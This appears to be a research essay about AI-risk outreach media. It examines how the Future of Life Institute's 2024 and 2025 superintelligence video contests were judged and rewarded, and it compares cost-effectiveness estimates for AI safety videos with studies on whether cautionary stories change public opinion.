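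The briefs of 2022 and 2025 are hard to reconcile. Every world in the first contest had to include AGI, while Aguirre wants governments to prevent it. A team that won in 2022 with a happy story about life with AGI would have had to argue against that story in 2025. Aguirre was involved both times, and appears in a video FLI made about the first contest. FLI used its prize money to spread Keep The Future Human, although Aguirre writes in the essay's *Acknowledgements* that it gives his own opinions, which are compatible with FLI's official position but do not represent it.

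In 2025, FLI's contest page still asked for visions of a good future with AI and suggested a special prize for the best one. But entrants also had to show that they understood the essay, so the safest hopeful story was one in which people stopped short of building AGI.

The LTFF's 2025 grant to Suzy Shepherd was for a film that would give people an "accurate and emotive understanding" of the risk. This is closer to FLI's 2024 brief than to its 2025 brief, because the goal was for viewers to understand a danger rather than support a policy. The LTFF also chose among messages that applicants proposed, whereas FLI set the message before anyone started work.

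### What the judges praised

The Future of Life Institute printed 26 judges' comments, two beside each of the 13 works it featured in 2024. These comments are the best evidence of what the judges valued, but FLI chose which ones to print and marked cuts in nine of them. They also represent some judges more than others. Beatrice Erkers wrote five, Eddy Altmann and Justin Liang wrote four each, and Ben Cumming and Emily Schwartz wrote one each.

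The judges most often praised clear explanation. In at least ten comments, they called a work informative or said it explained the subject well. Altmann liked the magazine covers because they showed how complex the issues are without overloading the reader. Elise Racine wrote that the interview with Yoshua Bengio made misuse, misalignment and loss of control clear to a general audience.

Seven comments on five works praise accuracy, plausibility or the use of sources. Some of this praise is generous. Alexis Harrell thought the predictions in *ZARA MARS* were "relatively accurate" and added that readers expect some sensationalism from a comic book. Erkers and Liang both liked the references in *Beyond Control*, though footnotes alone don't show that the sources support the story. Neither comment on *Writing Doom* mentions accuracy, even though it was one of the three criteria.

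Both of those comments praise the film's different points of view. Liang similarly called *Beyond Control* a balanced debate about the harms and benefits of superintelligence, and Erkers was glad that Gavin Raffloer and Aaron Reslink's video covered both. The judges seem to have wanted works that felt fair. But a film can give five characters different opinions and still lead them all to the same conclusion, as *Writing Doom* more or less does.

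Five comments praise a work for covering a variety of risks, themes or examples, and all five are about prizewinners. This is only weak evidence that the judges preferred breadth, because three of the comments come from Sofia Pires, and FLI printed none of her comments on the honourable mentions. Pires praised *The Great Plan* for covering surveillance, climate change, inequality and authoritarian government as well as loss of control. Most of these are familiar political worries that would matter without a superintelligence, and she did not mark the story down for including them.

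Erkers, a judge who runs Existential Hope, gave the clearest praise for hope. She loved that *Beyond Control* was "not all doomy" and ended with some hope. Her preference is unsurprising given her role, and it doesn't show that the panel as a whole wanted hopeful endings. The story received an honourable mention but no money.

### What they faulted

Two of the 12 comments on prizewinners include a criticism, compared with 11 of the 14 on honourable mentions. FLI may have cut more criticism from the comments on winners, but the difference is large and the criticisms are specific.

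Length bothered the judges most. In five comments on four works, they said or implied that a work took too long. Altmann "struggled to stay engaged" with the 80-minute *Lethal Intelligence Guide* and suggested turning it into a series that appealed more to the emotions. Erkers thought Troy Bradley's 34-minute video would have been great at 7 to 12 minutes, while Liang suggested 10 to 15. Altmann also thought a series of short clips would probably work better than the prizewinning interview with Bengio.

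A short running time alone was not enough. Erkers praised Raffloer and Reslink for keeping their video to nine minutes, but doubted that anyone would watch it all and wished that the illustrations had some colour. But neither printed comment on *Writing Doom* includes a complaint about its 27 minutes, although the film is only seven minutes shorter than Bradley's video. Judges probably objected less to length when they enjoyed the video.

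More than half of the judges' comments mention artwork, sound, animation or overall presentation, though FLI gave no separate marks for craft that year. Eleanor (presumably Eleanor Watson) thought the production of *Lethal Intelligence Guide* was good but not quite good enough for a film. She also wanted more polish from Raffloer and Reslink. Attention to production quality favours people with professional skills or equipment. The judges also considered who could use a work. Erkers called *Ctrl+Cmd* fun and ambitious, but too slow for a busy person and a poor choice for people who don't play games.

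In their comments, the judges mostly accepted a work's message and graded how well the work delivered it. The main exception is Liang's complaint about the puzzling scores in *Ctrl+Cmd*. He objected to pessimism without an explanation, which is a criticism of the game's message as well as its design.

According to *AI Fables Writing Contest Winners*, a much smaller fiction contest awarded its $1,500 first prize to *The King and the Golem*, by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. The organisers admired the story for exploring how hard it is to verify that a person, a tool or a belief deserves trust, and for showing that trusting nothing has drawbacks too. A reader could take from it reasons to be cautious about AI, but not too cautious. Few of FLI's printed comments discuss a story's central idea like this, perhaps because FLI had asked its judges how well each work conveyed an idea FLI had already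 chosen.

### The dangers and remedies in the winning works

The table classifies the 13 works FLI featured in 2024 and the five grand prize winners of 2025, based mainly on how their makers, the judges and FLI describe them. "Awareness" means the makers hoped to get people thinking or talking, without backing a particular policy.

| Work | Main danger | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| **2024 prizewinners** | | |
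| *Writing Doom* | Misaligned goals, loss of control | Halt superintelligence until people can control it |
| *6 Magazine Covers from the Future* | Misaligned goals | Awareness, alignment |
| *How AI threatens humanity* | Misuse, misaligned goals, loss of control | None stated |
| *Superintelligence: The End of Humanity or Our Golden Age?* | Not specified | Awareness |
| *The Great Plan* | Loss of control | None stated |
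| *ZARA MARS* | Misuse, misaligned goals | Awareness |
| **2024 honourable mentions** | | |
| Ramiro Castro's beginner's guide | Misaligned goals | Awareness |
| *Beyond Control* | Loss of control | None stated |
| *Ctrl+Cmd* | A company's choices | None stated |
| *Lethal Intelligence Guide* | Not specified | Awareness |
| *The Benefits and Dangers of Artificial Superintelligence* | Misaligned goals, loss of control | Awareness, alignment |
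| *This Is Not A Game* | Not specified | Awareness |
| *What Comes After the Human Era?* | Not specified | None stated |
| **2025 grand prize winners** | | |
| *The AI After Tomorrow* | Loss of control | Contain AGI, probably through regulation |
| *The Alignment Game* | Not specified | Regulation |
| *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* | Race to AGI | Regulation to halt AGI |
| *The Choice Before Us* | Company race, misaligned goals | Safety rules, and Tool AI instead of AGI |
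| *The Button* | Company race | None stated |

Eight of the 13 works from 2024 deal with misaligned goals, loss of control or both, the main dangers in FLI's brief. Only two give much attention to people who misuse AI. None has a race between companies or countries as its main danger, although the writers in *Writing Doom* end up planning a season about stopping such a race.

An AI race is the main danger in three of the five grand prize winners of 2025. This almost certainly reflects the essay *Keep the Future Human*, which devotes a chapter to the race for AGI. A race also gives writers a human character with a difficult choice, which a misaligned machine does not. The researcher in *The Button* and the player of *The Choice Before Us* both understand the danger but are still under pressure to keep going.

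The remedies changed even more. Only one of the 13 works from 2024 clearly calls for a halt, and none of their makers' summaries mentions regulation. In 2025, four of the five grand prize winners include regulation, a halt to AGI or both. The 2024 summaries are only two or three sentences long, so some of those works may propose policies that their makers didn't mention. But the gap is big, and the change in the brief explains it well.

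The 2024 works also differ on what people should do. The makers of the magazine covers want a global conversation about aligning superintelligence with human values, and Raffloer and Reslink direct viewers to groups that work on alignment. Both remedies allow building a superintelligence once it is safe. Castro told the Future of Life Institute that his video ends with the message that AI should empower humanity "while safeguarding AI innovation", and that the public should have a say. A technology company could endorse most of that message. A 2025 entry that offered only these remedies would have missed the main point of Aguirre's essay.

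No rewarded work in the table appears to dispute that superintelligence is dangerous, though several discuss more hopeful possibilities. Zeaus Koh and Nainika Gupta present a golden age as one possible outcome, Captain Zara talks about whether an AI system could be benevolent, and Jurgen Gravestein's quiz covers myths about superintelligence as well as risks. None of them is described as arguing that superintelligence is impossible, easy to control or too unlikely to worry about. Katja Grace's doubts about whether capable systems will pursue goals at all were on FLI's own reading list and would make a good subject for a film, but none of the 13 works seems to be about them.

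All five grand prize winners of 2025 centre on a danger. Adekoya's hopeful story set in 2050 is not among them. Hopeful works may have done better among the runner-up and special prizes.

### Whether FLI's message decided the result

The weight of the first criterion is a strong reason to think that the contest favored films that agreed with FLI. A brilliant film arguing that superintelligence is harmless might score 1 out of 10 for conveying the risks and 9 on each of the other two criteria, for a total of 19. A duller film that agrees with FLI might score 7, 7 and 6, for a total of 20, and win even if all three criteria count equally. If the first counts double, it wins by 27 to 20. FLI called the first criterion the most important, though its exact weight is unknown.

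The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also cited its contest's message as a reason for awarding its largest prize to *Writing Doom*. It wrote that the film stood out for delivering on "the key message of our contest" while also being striking and entertaining. Shepherd had borrowed a line from the brief. FLI considered the message when it decided to add $20,000 to the prize money, though the film might still have won without the message, because the judges also liked the script and production.

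The panel's makeup, however, is evidence that FLI's staff had limited influence on the result. If nine judges each marked an entry out of 10 and FLI averaged the marks, Cumming, the only judge on FLI's staff, could have changed the average by at most 1.1 points. That could decide a close contest, but it couldn't make a winner of a work the other judges disliked. His one printed comment is about *This Is Not A Game*, which won no money.

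However, a judge from outside FLI may share its views. Harrell and Racine both taught AI governance for BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety. Schwartz had appeared on a panel with Aguirre earlier in 2024. Such links are common in a small field and don't suggest that anyone judged unfairly, but FLI chose all nine judges and gave them its criteria. The choice of Liang and of Altmann, who had organised an event on positive uses of AI in the creative industries, is better evidence that FLI wanted some variety.

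FLI offered the counter-arguments on the reading list only as objections to answer, so they are weaker evidence of openness. They may still have led to better works, because a film like Shepherd's depends on objections and replies.

The losing works are the best evidence against the claim. *Lethal Intelligence Guide* won no money, though few works could match FLI's aims more closely. *The Great Plan* won $10,000 without ever revealing what its AI system was doing. These results would be hard to explain if the judges had simply rewarded the most forceful version of FLI's argument. They make sense if most of the featured works met the first requirement and the judges then chose the ones people would enjoy and finish.

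In 2024, therefore, works seem to have had a chance only if they fit FLI's message, and craft, clarity and length strongly influenced which of them won. The message probably had most of its effect before the judging began, when people read the brief and decided whether to enter. A filmmaker who thought the danger was exaggerated had little reason to make a film for this contest.

The same thing happens when a funder wants the opposite message. The Future Vision XPRIZE called for optimistic films and drew more than 2,500 entries. In the winner, *The Gifted*, an 11-year-old boy recreates his late mother's voice in code, and what emerges across the town's networks quietly cares for everybody, according to *Filmmaker Jeff Synthesized Wins Future Vision XPRIZE With 'The Gifted'* (2026).

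The case for FLI's influence is much stronger for 2025, when Aguirre and his colleagues judged works about his own essay. No judge from outside FLI could object if they preferred a faithful summary to a better story. Even so, they gave one of the five largest prizes to *The Button*, which is sympathetic to people who work at AI companies and, as FLI describes it, recommends no policy.

FLI has not published its judges' scores or the entries it rejected, of which there were about 167 in 2024 and at least 276 in 2025. If several well-made rejected works questioned the danger and scored highly on everything except conveying the risks, they clearly lost because they did not carry FLI's message. But perhaps nobody submitted such a work, and the judges never had to choose between a good film and the right message. FLI could do much to show which of these happened by releasing anonymous scores for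 each criterion and a one-line summary of each entry.

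## Who saw the works and at what cost

*Writing Doom* had 1.2 million views on YouTube by July 2026, according to Shepherd's funding request for her next film. It went online on 24 October 2024, according to Pluimers's blog, and had about 507,000 views around September 2025, when a commenter on the EA Forum tried to work out what those views had cost. It gained roughly 47,000 views a month up to then and at least 70,000 a month afterwards. *Artificial Super Intelligence*, posted in August 2025, describes coming across the film while scrolling through YouTube, so it was still reaching people who weren't looking for it.

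The other winning works are harder to compare. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gives no audience figures with the 13 works it featured in 2024. YouTube shows a view count for each video, but a poster series or graphic novel on an ordinary website usually has no public counter. For a print-and-play board game, downloads are a poor measure of how many people played, because one person may download it and never play, while another plays it with 20 friends.

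Even for *Writing Doom*, very little is known about who watched. The Future of Life Institute wrote in its results newsletter that entrants had aimed their work mainly at the general public. Of the 11 YouTube comments that Pluimers copied, one came from someone who had worked on machine learning for years, another from a student of the subject, and a third from someone who recommended Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. People who know a subject are more likely to comment on it, so these three comments can't show what share of the audience was new to AI risk.

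YouTube gives creators some information about their viewers' ages and countries, but not about what the viewers knew beforehand. Suzy Shepherd has said it is always hard to tell what effect a film is having, especially on people who know little about AI.

### Counting minutes instead of views

A view may last a few seconds or a whole film. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025), Marcus Abramovitch therefore estimated the minutes people spent watching each channel and divided them by the cost. He chooses grants for Manifund, and Austin Chen of Manifund worked on the estimates with him. Manifund had an interest in the answer because videos were among its most popular projects and Chen was considering a fellowship for creators at Mox.

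The full calculation is:

Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar = (views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment) ÷ cost

Abramovitch took view counts and video lengths from YouTube. He assumed that people watched 33 per cent of each video on average, unless the creator sent him better data. He counted the creator's time as a cost at a market salary, even if nobody paid for it, because the creator could have done other work. He subtracted advertising and sponsorship income from the costs, since a channel that earns money needs less from donors.

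The last three terms before the cost are ratings:

- **Audience** is 1 for a person chosen at random from the whole world, and higher for people with more influence, money or talent. Abramovitch expected most ratings to fall between 1 and 10, but said that an audience consisting only of the US president might deserve a billion.
- **Fidelity** measures how well a video conveys an important message, compared with the average AI safety video by the YouTuber Robert Miles. If a donor would trade two minutes of another video for one minute of Miles, the other video gets 0.5.
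- **Alignment** runs from −1 to 1 and measures how close the message is to the one the donor most wants to spread. A donor who wants viewers to take up careers in AI safety, and values a call to pause AI half as much, would give 0.5 to a video that calls for a pause.

Two donors can therefore watch the same video and disagree about whether it did any good. FLI would give *Writing Doom* a high alignment rating, while someone who thinks the danger is a myth would give it a negative one.

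The audience ratings also give little credit for reaching people who had never met these ideas, as FLI wanted to do, because they favour likely recruits to AI safety. Abramovitch rated Miles's audience at 12 and that of Rational Animations, which makes animated explainers, at 4. He had asked about 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers, and all mentioned Miles first. Three told him they worked in the field because of Miles's videos. But he found nearly all of the 50 around Mox or at a regular social event, and he acknowledged that this biased the answers towards San Francisco and AI safety.

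Good channels produced about 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Channels that earned their own money, such as AI Species and Cognitive Revolution, did best, as did well-made videos of 5 to 30 minutes. Long podcasts and very short clips did worse.

Abramovitch compared these figures with cruder ways to buy attention. Paying people the average global income, about $6 an hour, to watch videos would buy 10 minutes per dollar. Promoting a video on YouTube would buy about 8. A Super Bowl advertisement would also buy about 8, or 24 if each American viewer counts three times. At about 3 cents for a 15-second view, the $500 that FLI offered some entrants for distribution in 2025 would buy roughly 17,000 views but only about 4,200 minutes of viewing, as much as 460 people watching for nine minutes each.

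Newspaper articles may be about as cost-effective as videos. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which places articles about AI in the press, estimated 254 minutes of reading per dollar, before adjusting for quality, but thought the readership figures used in the estimate might be too high.

### How reliable the estimates are

Creators soon found mistakes. Michaël Trazzi, who makes documentaries, interviews and short clips about AI safety, pointed out that Abramovitch had credited FLI's podcast with 17 million views, which was the total for FLI's whole channel. By his count, the podcast had about one million views, and three videos about killer drones and nuclear war had about 12 million, most of the channel's total.

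Trazzi's TikTok account had been watched about ten times as much as the estimate assumed. Trazzi and Abramovitch also disagreed about its cost. Trazzi wanted to count only the four weeks for which he had received a grant, at $2,000 a week. Abramovitch counted all 13 weeks of work, because otherwise anyone could look cheap for a while by not paying themselves. Even with all 13 weeks counted, the corrected figure was 160 viewer-minutes per dollar instead of 18.

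Miles, whose work was the standard for everyone else's fidelity rating, also disputed his figures. Abramovitch had assumed that Miles's work cost $1 million over ten years. Miles replied that he had received only about $300,000 in grants, and that the estimate left out his popular videos for another channel, Computerphile. He calculated that it understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of at least 12. Chen answered that the $1 million was meant to include unpaid time, which would explain much of the difference in cost but not why the Computerphile viewers were left out.

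These errors are normal in a first attempt, and Abramovitch published his spreadsheet so that people could correct it. He warned that his results should not cause large shifts in funding. An estimate that can change by a factor of ten is too uncertain to show whether a contest or a grant is the better use of $20,000.

Abramovitch also chose channels that already existed. A donor estimating the return on new videos needs to include grantees who made three videos and gave up. Similarly, counting only the winner's audience in a contest leaves out the other entries.

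### What a dollar bought with *Writing Doom*

The EA Forum commenter applied the first part of the method to Shepherd's film. If the average viewer watched one third of its 27 minutes, the total was:

507,000 × 27 × 1/3 = 4,563,000 viewer-minutes

Dividing this by the $20,000 grand prize gives 228 viewer-minutes per dollar. At 1.2 million views, the total is 10.8 million viewer-minutes, or 540 per dollar. Because the prize is fixed, the cost per viewer-minute falls as people keep watching the film.

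The 228 is not directly comparable with Abramovitch's range of 150 to 300, because his range includes the three ratings and the 228 does not. Ratings of 4 for audience, 0.5 for fidelity and 1 for alignment would double the 228 to 456, while ratings of 2, 0.3 and 0.5 would cut it to 68. Both sets of ratings are defensible. The commenter thought that short films like this one changed minds more per minute than ordinary videos about AI safety, but did not expect the film to produce many researchers. Abramovitch later obtained Shepherd's own data and added the film to his table of unadjusted results.

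The prize is also a poor measure of what the film cost. FLI paid it after Shepherd had finished, and her expenses might have been higher or lower. Trazzi guessed that she spent less than $20,000, and possibly less than $10,000. The table shows the result for four definitions of cost, assuming in each case that people watched a third of the film.

| What counts as the cost | Amount | Minutes per dollar at 507,000 views | Minutes per dollar at 1.2 million views |
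|---|---|---|---|
| The grand prize | $20,000 | 228 | 540 |
| All the prizes of 2024 | $70,000 | 65 | 154 |
| $10,000 in expenses and 13 weeks of Shepherd's time at $2,000 a week | $36,000 | 127 | 300 |
| 40 hours of work on each of 180 entries, at $25 an hour | $180,000 | 25 | 60 |

FLI could not have paid for *Writing Doom* alone, because it didn't know who would win. The $70,000 is therefore a fairer measure of FLI's cost, although it excludes the cost of the staff who ran the contest. The September 2025 figure also excludes the audiences of the other five prizewinners. If each had reached 100,000 people with a ten-minute video, and viewers had watched a third of it, the figure would rise from 65 to 89.

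The third definition is the closest to Abramovitch's method because it includes pay for Shepherd's time, but it leaves out any actors or crew who worked for less than their usual rate. The last definition counts the work of all entrants, including those who didn't win. It leaves out the prizes because they transferred money from FLI to artists without requiring more work. This definition is the least favorable to a contest, and it doesn't count the audiences of the other entries.

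Someone who added the LTFF's $25,000 to the prize by mistake, although it paid for *Seat at the Table*, would reduce 228 to 101.

The score also depends on how much of a video people watch. Trazzi said that people watched about 40 per cent of a good 12-minute video on his YouTube channel, but only 12 per cent of his most popular podcasts. *Writing Doom* would score 274 at the first rate and 82 at the second, instead of 228.

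Advertising would probably not have covered the film's cost in its first year. Drew Spartz, who runs AI Species, said a long YouTube video earns roughly $3 to $10 in advertising per thousand views. At those rates, the first 507,000 views would have earned about $1,500 to $5,000. Sponsors pay several times more, but an unknown channel with one film is unlikely to have any.

### Videos with money up front

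FLI also gave $20,000 to a documentary Trazzi was making about SB 1047, a Californian bill on the safety of large AI models that the state's governor vetoed in 2024. Trazzi had expected the film to take 6 weeks and cost $55,000, but it took 27 weeks and cost $157,000, about $14,000 more than he raised.

Trazzi described several problems. He hurried to finish a rough cut for a conference in November 2024, but most of that work became useless when he changed editor and software. Wildfires in Los Angeles then disrupted his main editor's work. He couldn't hire enough people until he had raised more money, and by February he had seven working full-time. Editing took about 45 per cent of the budget, and his salary about 9 per cent.

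With the film finished but no outlet for it, Trazzi spent most of April waiting for publications such as the *New York Times* and *Wired*. Some showed strong interest, but the film didn't fit their rules. He released it on YouTube on 5 May 2025, and by the time he wrote his account it had 20,000 views and 2,500 hours (150,000 minutes) of viewing there, or about one minute per dollar. The film also had 100,000 views on X. Even if those lasted as long on average as the YouTube views, which is unlikely, the total would be less than six minutes per dollar.

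Trazzi also wanted lawmakers to see the film, and was discussing a screening at the British Parliament. A few dozen legislators might matter more than thousands of other viewers, but a count of minutes watched would not reflect that unless someone gave the legislators a very high audience rating. He said that next time he would arrange distribution first, spend more on marketing and begin by explaining what AI safety is.

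80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, did far better with its YouTube channel, AI in Context. Its first long video, *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, tells the story of the forecast *AI 2027*. The team expected 15,000 to 50,000 views. The video had 8.9 million by late December 2025 and later passed 10 million. The second, about the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", passed 3 million.

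The first video cost about $50,000 in direct expenses and took roughly 450 hours of staff time. 80,000 Hours put the total, including staff time, at about $160,000. It had earlier given Abramovitch a figure of $126,000, presumably because it valued the same work differently.

| Video | Cost, including at least some of the makers' time | Minutes watched | Minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Writing Doom* | $36,000 (assumed) | 10.8 million by July 2026 (estimated) | 300 |
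| SB 1047 documentary | $157,000 | 150,000 on YouTube in 2025 | 1 |
| *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence* | $160,000 | 84 million by December 2025 | 525 |
| "MechaHitler" video | $174,000 | 25 million by December 2025 | 144 |

On average, people watched 25 per cent of the documentary and 29 per cent of the first AI in Context video. Both run for about half an hour, so they are better comparisons for *Writing Doom* than Trazzi's podcasts are. The assumption of one third was slightly too high, and using these rates instead would lower the commenter's 228 minutes per dollar to between about 170 and 200.

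Four videos are too few to show whether prizes or grants buy more viewing. The two from 80,000 Hours had the same presenter and similar budgets, and were promoted to the same 500,000 newsletter subscribers, yet one was watched for more than three times as many minutes as the other. The team underestimated the first video's audience by a factor of more than 100. If experienced makers can be that wrong about their own work, judges are unlikely to predict much better when they score an entrant's plan for reaching an audience, as FLI asked its judges to do in 2025.

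A prize protects a funder from delays like Trazzi's, but not from the risk that nobody will watch. FLI paid $20,000 for *Writing Doom* and $20,000 towards the documentary without knowing how many people would see either.

### Whether minutes are worth counting

In a comment on Abramovitch's estimates, Michael Dickens argued that the hundredth minute a person watches probably matters far less than the first. He ranked the channels by views per dollar, which put Trazzi's TikTok clips first with 217 and Miles at 7. Abramovitch replied that the value of extra minutes falls only slightly. He asked when anybody had last taken action because of a video under a minute long, and said he would rather have five or six million people watch for an hour than 100 million watch for two minutes. He wrote that a donor really wants to buy engagement, a career change, a protest or a letter to the government.

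Trazzi thought that in that case Abramovitch should count actions. His *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025) describes a video that the small channel Siliconversations released in May 2025. It showed people how to email their political representatives about AI in 17 seconds, using a tool from the campaign group ControlAI. Viewers sent more than 2,000 emails, and the video had at most 80,000 views, so there was at least one email for every 40 views. A video that Rational Animations made with ControlAI got 1.4 million views, but people at both organisations told Trazzi that it led to far fewer emails. Even 2,000 emails would have been only one for every 700 views.

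He attributed the difference to persistence, because the Siliconversations video was about nothing else. The viewers may also have differed, since someone who clicks on a 17-second trick for stopping AI is probably more willing to send an email than someone who wants to watch a cartoon. The count also can't show how many different people wrote or whether any politician changed a vote.

Trazzi proposed multiplying views by the share of viewers who do what a video asks. He also proposed keeping Abramovitch's three ratings and adding two more, for filling a gap that other videos leave and for originality. Because the formula multiplies all of these together, a film that asks nothing of its viewers scores zero, however original it is. Trazzi strongly recommended Shepherd's *Writing Doom* because he thought that one viewing would change a person's mind much more than the average of five videos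 about *AI 2027*, since it offers something different. His formula would still give the film a score of zero unless it asked viewers to do something.

He noticed part of this problem himself. A change of career can take years, and the video that first interests someone may get no credit. He preferred to compare videos that have the same purpose, and borrowed Chen's distinction between introducing people to a topic, persuading them to act and informing those who already work on it. FLI's 2024 contest asked for introductions, so emails are a poor test of its winners but a much better test of the 2025 winners, which FLI wanted to move people to act. *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* ends by telling viewers how they can help, and its makers could count how many follow the advice.

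80,000 Hours says it has little data on who watches its videos or whether they change anyone's behaviour. It guessed that an hour of viewing is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website. Its first video cost 11 cents per hour watched, so the equivalent of an hour's reading would cost between 33 cents and $33. It considers even the higher figure good value compared with its other programmes. For its third video, it built a new web page to help viewers find more background, skills or opportunities, because it thought it had not made the next steps clear enough before.

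Martin Percy, who makes interactive films, raised the more basic objection that Abramovitch had measured the cost of exposure and called it effectiveness. YouTube sells advertising, he argued, and advertisers need to know only that people saw their advertisement, not that they understood it. In the same discussion, Abramovitch had said he planned to give more weight to books and articles because reading takes more effort than watching. Percy answered that video need not be passive, because a film can include pauses for viewers to answer questions.

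In Percy's workshop *AI Basics: Thrills or Chills?*, participants say at the beginning and again at the end how important they think AI is. The share who compare it to the evolution of humans typically rises from about 10 per cent to about 40 per cent, and the share who compare it only to the internet falls from about 20 per cent to almost none. These figures are more informative than a view count, but Percy is reporting on his own product, and participants know by the end which answer the workshop favours. The change in opinion also doesn't show that they learned anything, since nobody knows how important AI will be.

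His stronger example is Lifesaver, an interactive film he made that teaches people to resuscitate someone whose heart has stopped. He cites peer-reviewed research in which its users did 29 per cent better than people trained face to face when tested six months later. Resuscitation has right and wrong steps, so it is much easier to test than a view about superintelligence.

Some parts of the case about AI can be tested in a similar way. A viewer of *Writing Doom* should be able to explain why a machine might behave well only until it is strong enough not to, whether or not they think such a machine is likely. Jurgen Gravestein's quiz from the 2024 contest already includes such questions, so he could find out what players learn by asking them again a month later.

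## Whether cautionary stories change minds

No funder appears to have published a survey comparing people's views before and after they saw a work it had funded. For *Writing Doom*, the best-known winner, Suzy Shepherd relies on anecdotal reports from viewers. The nearest evidence comes from studies of stories about other subjects, such as health, and from experiments with headlines, articles and talks about AI.

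### How stories might persuade

Psychologists call the experience of getting lost in a story "transportation." People following a plot have less attention left for disputing its claims, and stopping to argue would spoil their enjoyment. Characters also make a danger more concrete. Readers have never encountered a superintelligence, but in *The Button* they follow a frightened researcher and can see why that person keeps working.

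Transportation probably matters less for *Writing Doom*, because its characters spend most of the film raising objections. Viewers hear these objections even if they wouldn't have thought of them, so Shepherd has to persuade viewers with good answers.

People absorbed in a story may also miss its mistakes. *Ethical Implications of Story Domain, Teller, and Receiver*, a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) of storytelling in marketing, argues that stories raise ethical questions because they lead people to suspend disbelief. A viewer enjoying *Writing Doom* could easily accept Max's false claim about chess positions. Contests therefore have a good reason to score accuracy, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) stopped doing in 2025.

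*The As-If Machine* (2026) tested another way to make distant dangers feel close. Participants used an AI tool to imagine how a policy risk might affect them, though the tool did not write the story for them. People who felt closer to the risk also tended to have different attitudes to the policy, and this link was about 50% stronger for satellites than for science funding. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellites, so the researchers suggest that closeness matters more when opinions are less settled. If they are right, a film about superintelligence should have most effect on people who have heard little about it, the audience FLI wanted in 2024. But the tool's effect on attitudes was not very reliable.

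### The size of the effect and how long it lasts

Braddock and Dillard's *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (2016) combined 40 studies of attitudes with 7,132 participants and found an average correlation of 0.19 between exposure to a story and attitudes that agreed with it. If half the participants saw the story and attitudes follow a bell curve, about 65 of every 100 people who saw it would agree with it more than the average person who did not, compared with 50 if the story had no effect.

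The correlation was 0.17 for both beliefs and intentions. It was 0.23 for behaviour, but only five studies measured that. The results were mixed on whether fictional and true stories differed in effect, so they give little reason to prefer invented plots.

Stories about health seem to have a much smaller effect. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* found an average correlation of only 0.063 across 25 studies with 9,330 participants, which would lower the 65 in 100 to 55. Audio and video stories had a significant effect, while printed ones did not. This is more encouraging for filmmakers than for the makers of printed works such as *Beyond Control* and *ZARA MARS*.

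Video does not always have the strongest effect, however. *Let's Get Reel* (2026) compared an AI-generated video with a short text, a long text, and a long text with pictures. The researchers expected the video to produce the strongest emotional response, but it did not. The paper is about international relations and has not yet been peer-reviewed. A film with good actors might well do better than the AI-generated video.

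A funder also needs to know whether a story works better than a plain explanation, but many studies compare people who got a story with people who got no message. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, another meta-analysis on health, found that statistics influenced beliefs and attitudes more than stories did, while stories had more influence on what people intended to do. On that evidence, clear explainers might have suited FLI's 2024 contest, which aimed at understanding, and stories might have suited its 2025 contest, which aimed at action.

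There is less evidence about how long the effect lasts. *Long-term Persuasion Effects of Narrative Communication* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) examined both immediate and delayed effects. It included only studies that compared stories with other messages, which left 14 studies. The marketing meta-analysis describes the effects of stories as enduring. Some psychologists think the effects can grow over time, because people remember a claim after they have forgotten that it came from fiction. But these studies don't show how much of a short film's effect would remain after a year.

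### Experiments with warnings about AI

The largest experiments on AI warnings used headlines. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their hypotheses in advance. They showed participants five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, and showed a control group nothing.

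The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the rating rose by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale, also used in the third experiment, it rose by 0.31, which was too small to be reliable once the researchers allowed for the number of hypotheses they tested.

The experiments mainly tested a common criticism, that talk of extinction distracts people from harms such as biased algorithms and deepfakes. The results showed no consistent sign of this. In the second experiment, people who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result was borderline, and the third experiment did not reproduce it. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

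A film about superintelligence is therefore unlikely to make viewers care less about present harms. It might still draw money or regulators' attention away from them, a question that *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, describes as unresolved. The experiments also can't show how strongly a film would affect people, because participants read only five headlines, which take a minute or two and have no plot.

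Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans a longer text, a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI. Afterwards, the readers viewed AI's effect on society less positively and had less confidence in safety testing. The result for loss of control, the central idea in FLI's 2024 brief, was inconclusive. The researchers asked different questions about control before and after the reading, which may have hidden a small change.

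In the main part of the experiment, another 718 people read neutral articles that described AI in either human or more mechanical terms. The wording made little difference to their views, which suggests that Shepherd did no great harm by keeping the line about ChatGPT wanting to be helpful.

A public event at Harvard in March 2026 was closer in form to *Writing Doom*. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed an audience that had come to hear about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, Kestin raised questions and objections for another 35, and then the audience asked questions. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the average estimated chance of AI causing extinction or something similarly bad rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

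Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. This fits the idea that unsettled opinions are easier to change, but these groups are very small.

The audience was also unusual in that its initial median estimate was about 50 per cent, compared with 5 per cent among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Only half of the roughly 180 people present completed both surveys, there was no control group, and some respondents may have given higher answers because they had just spent an hour with the speaker. The study suggests that a film in which one person answers objections could shift people's estimates by several points, but it is not evidence that the film would have this effect on people who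 came across it on YouTube.

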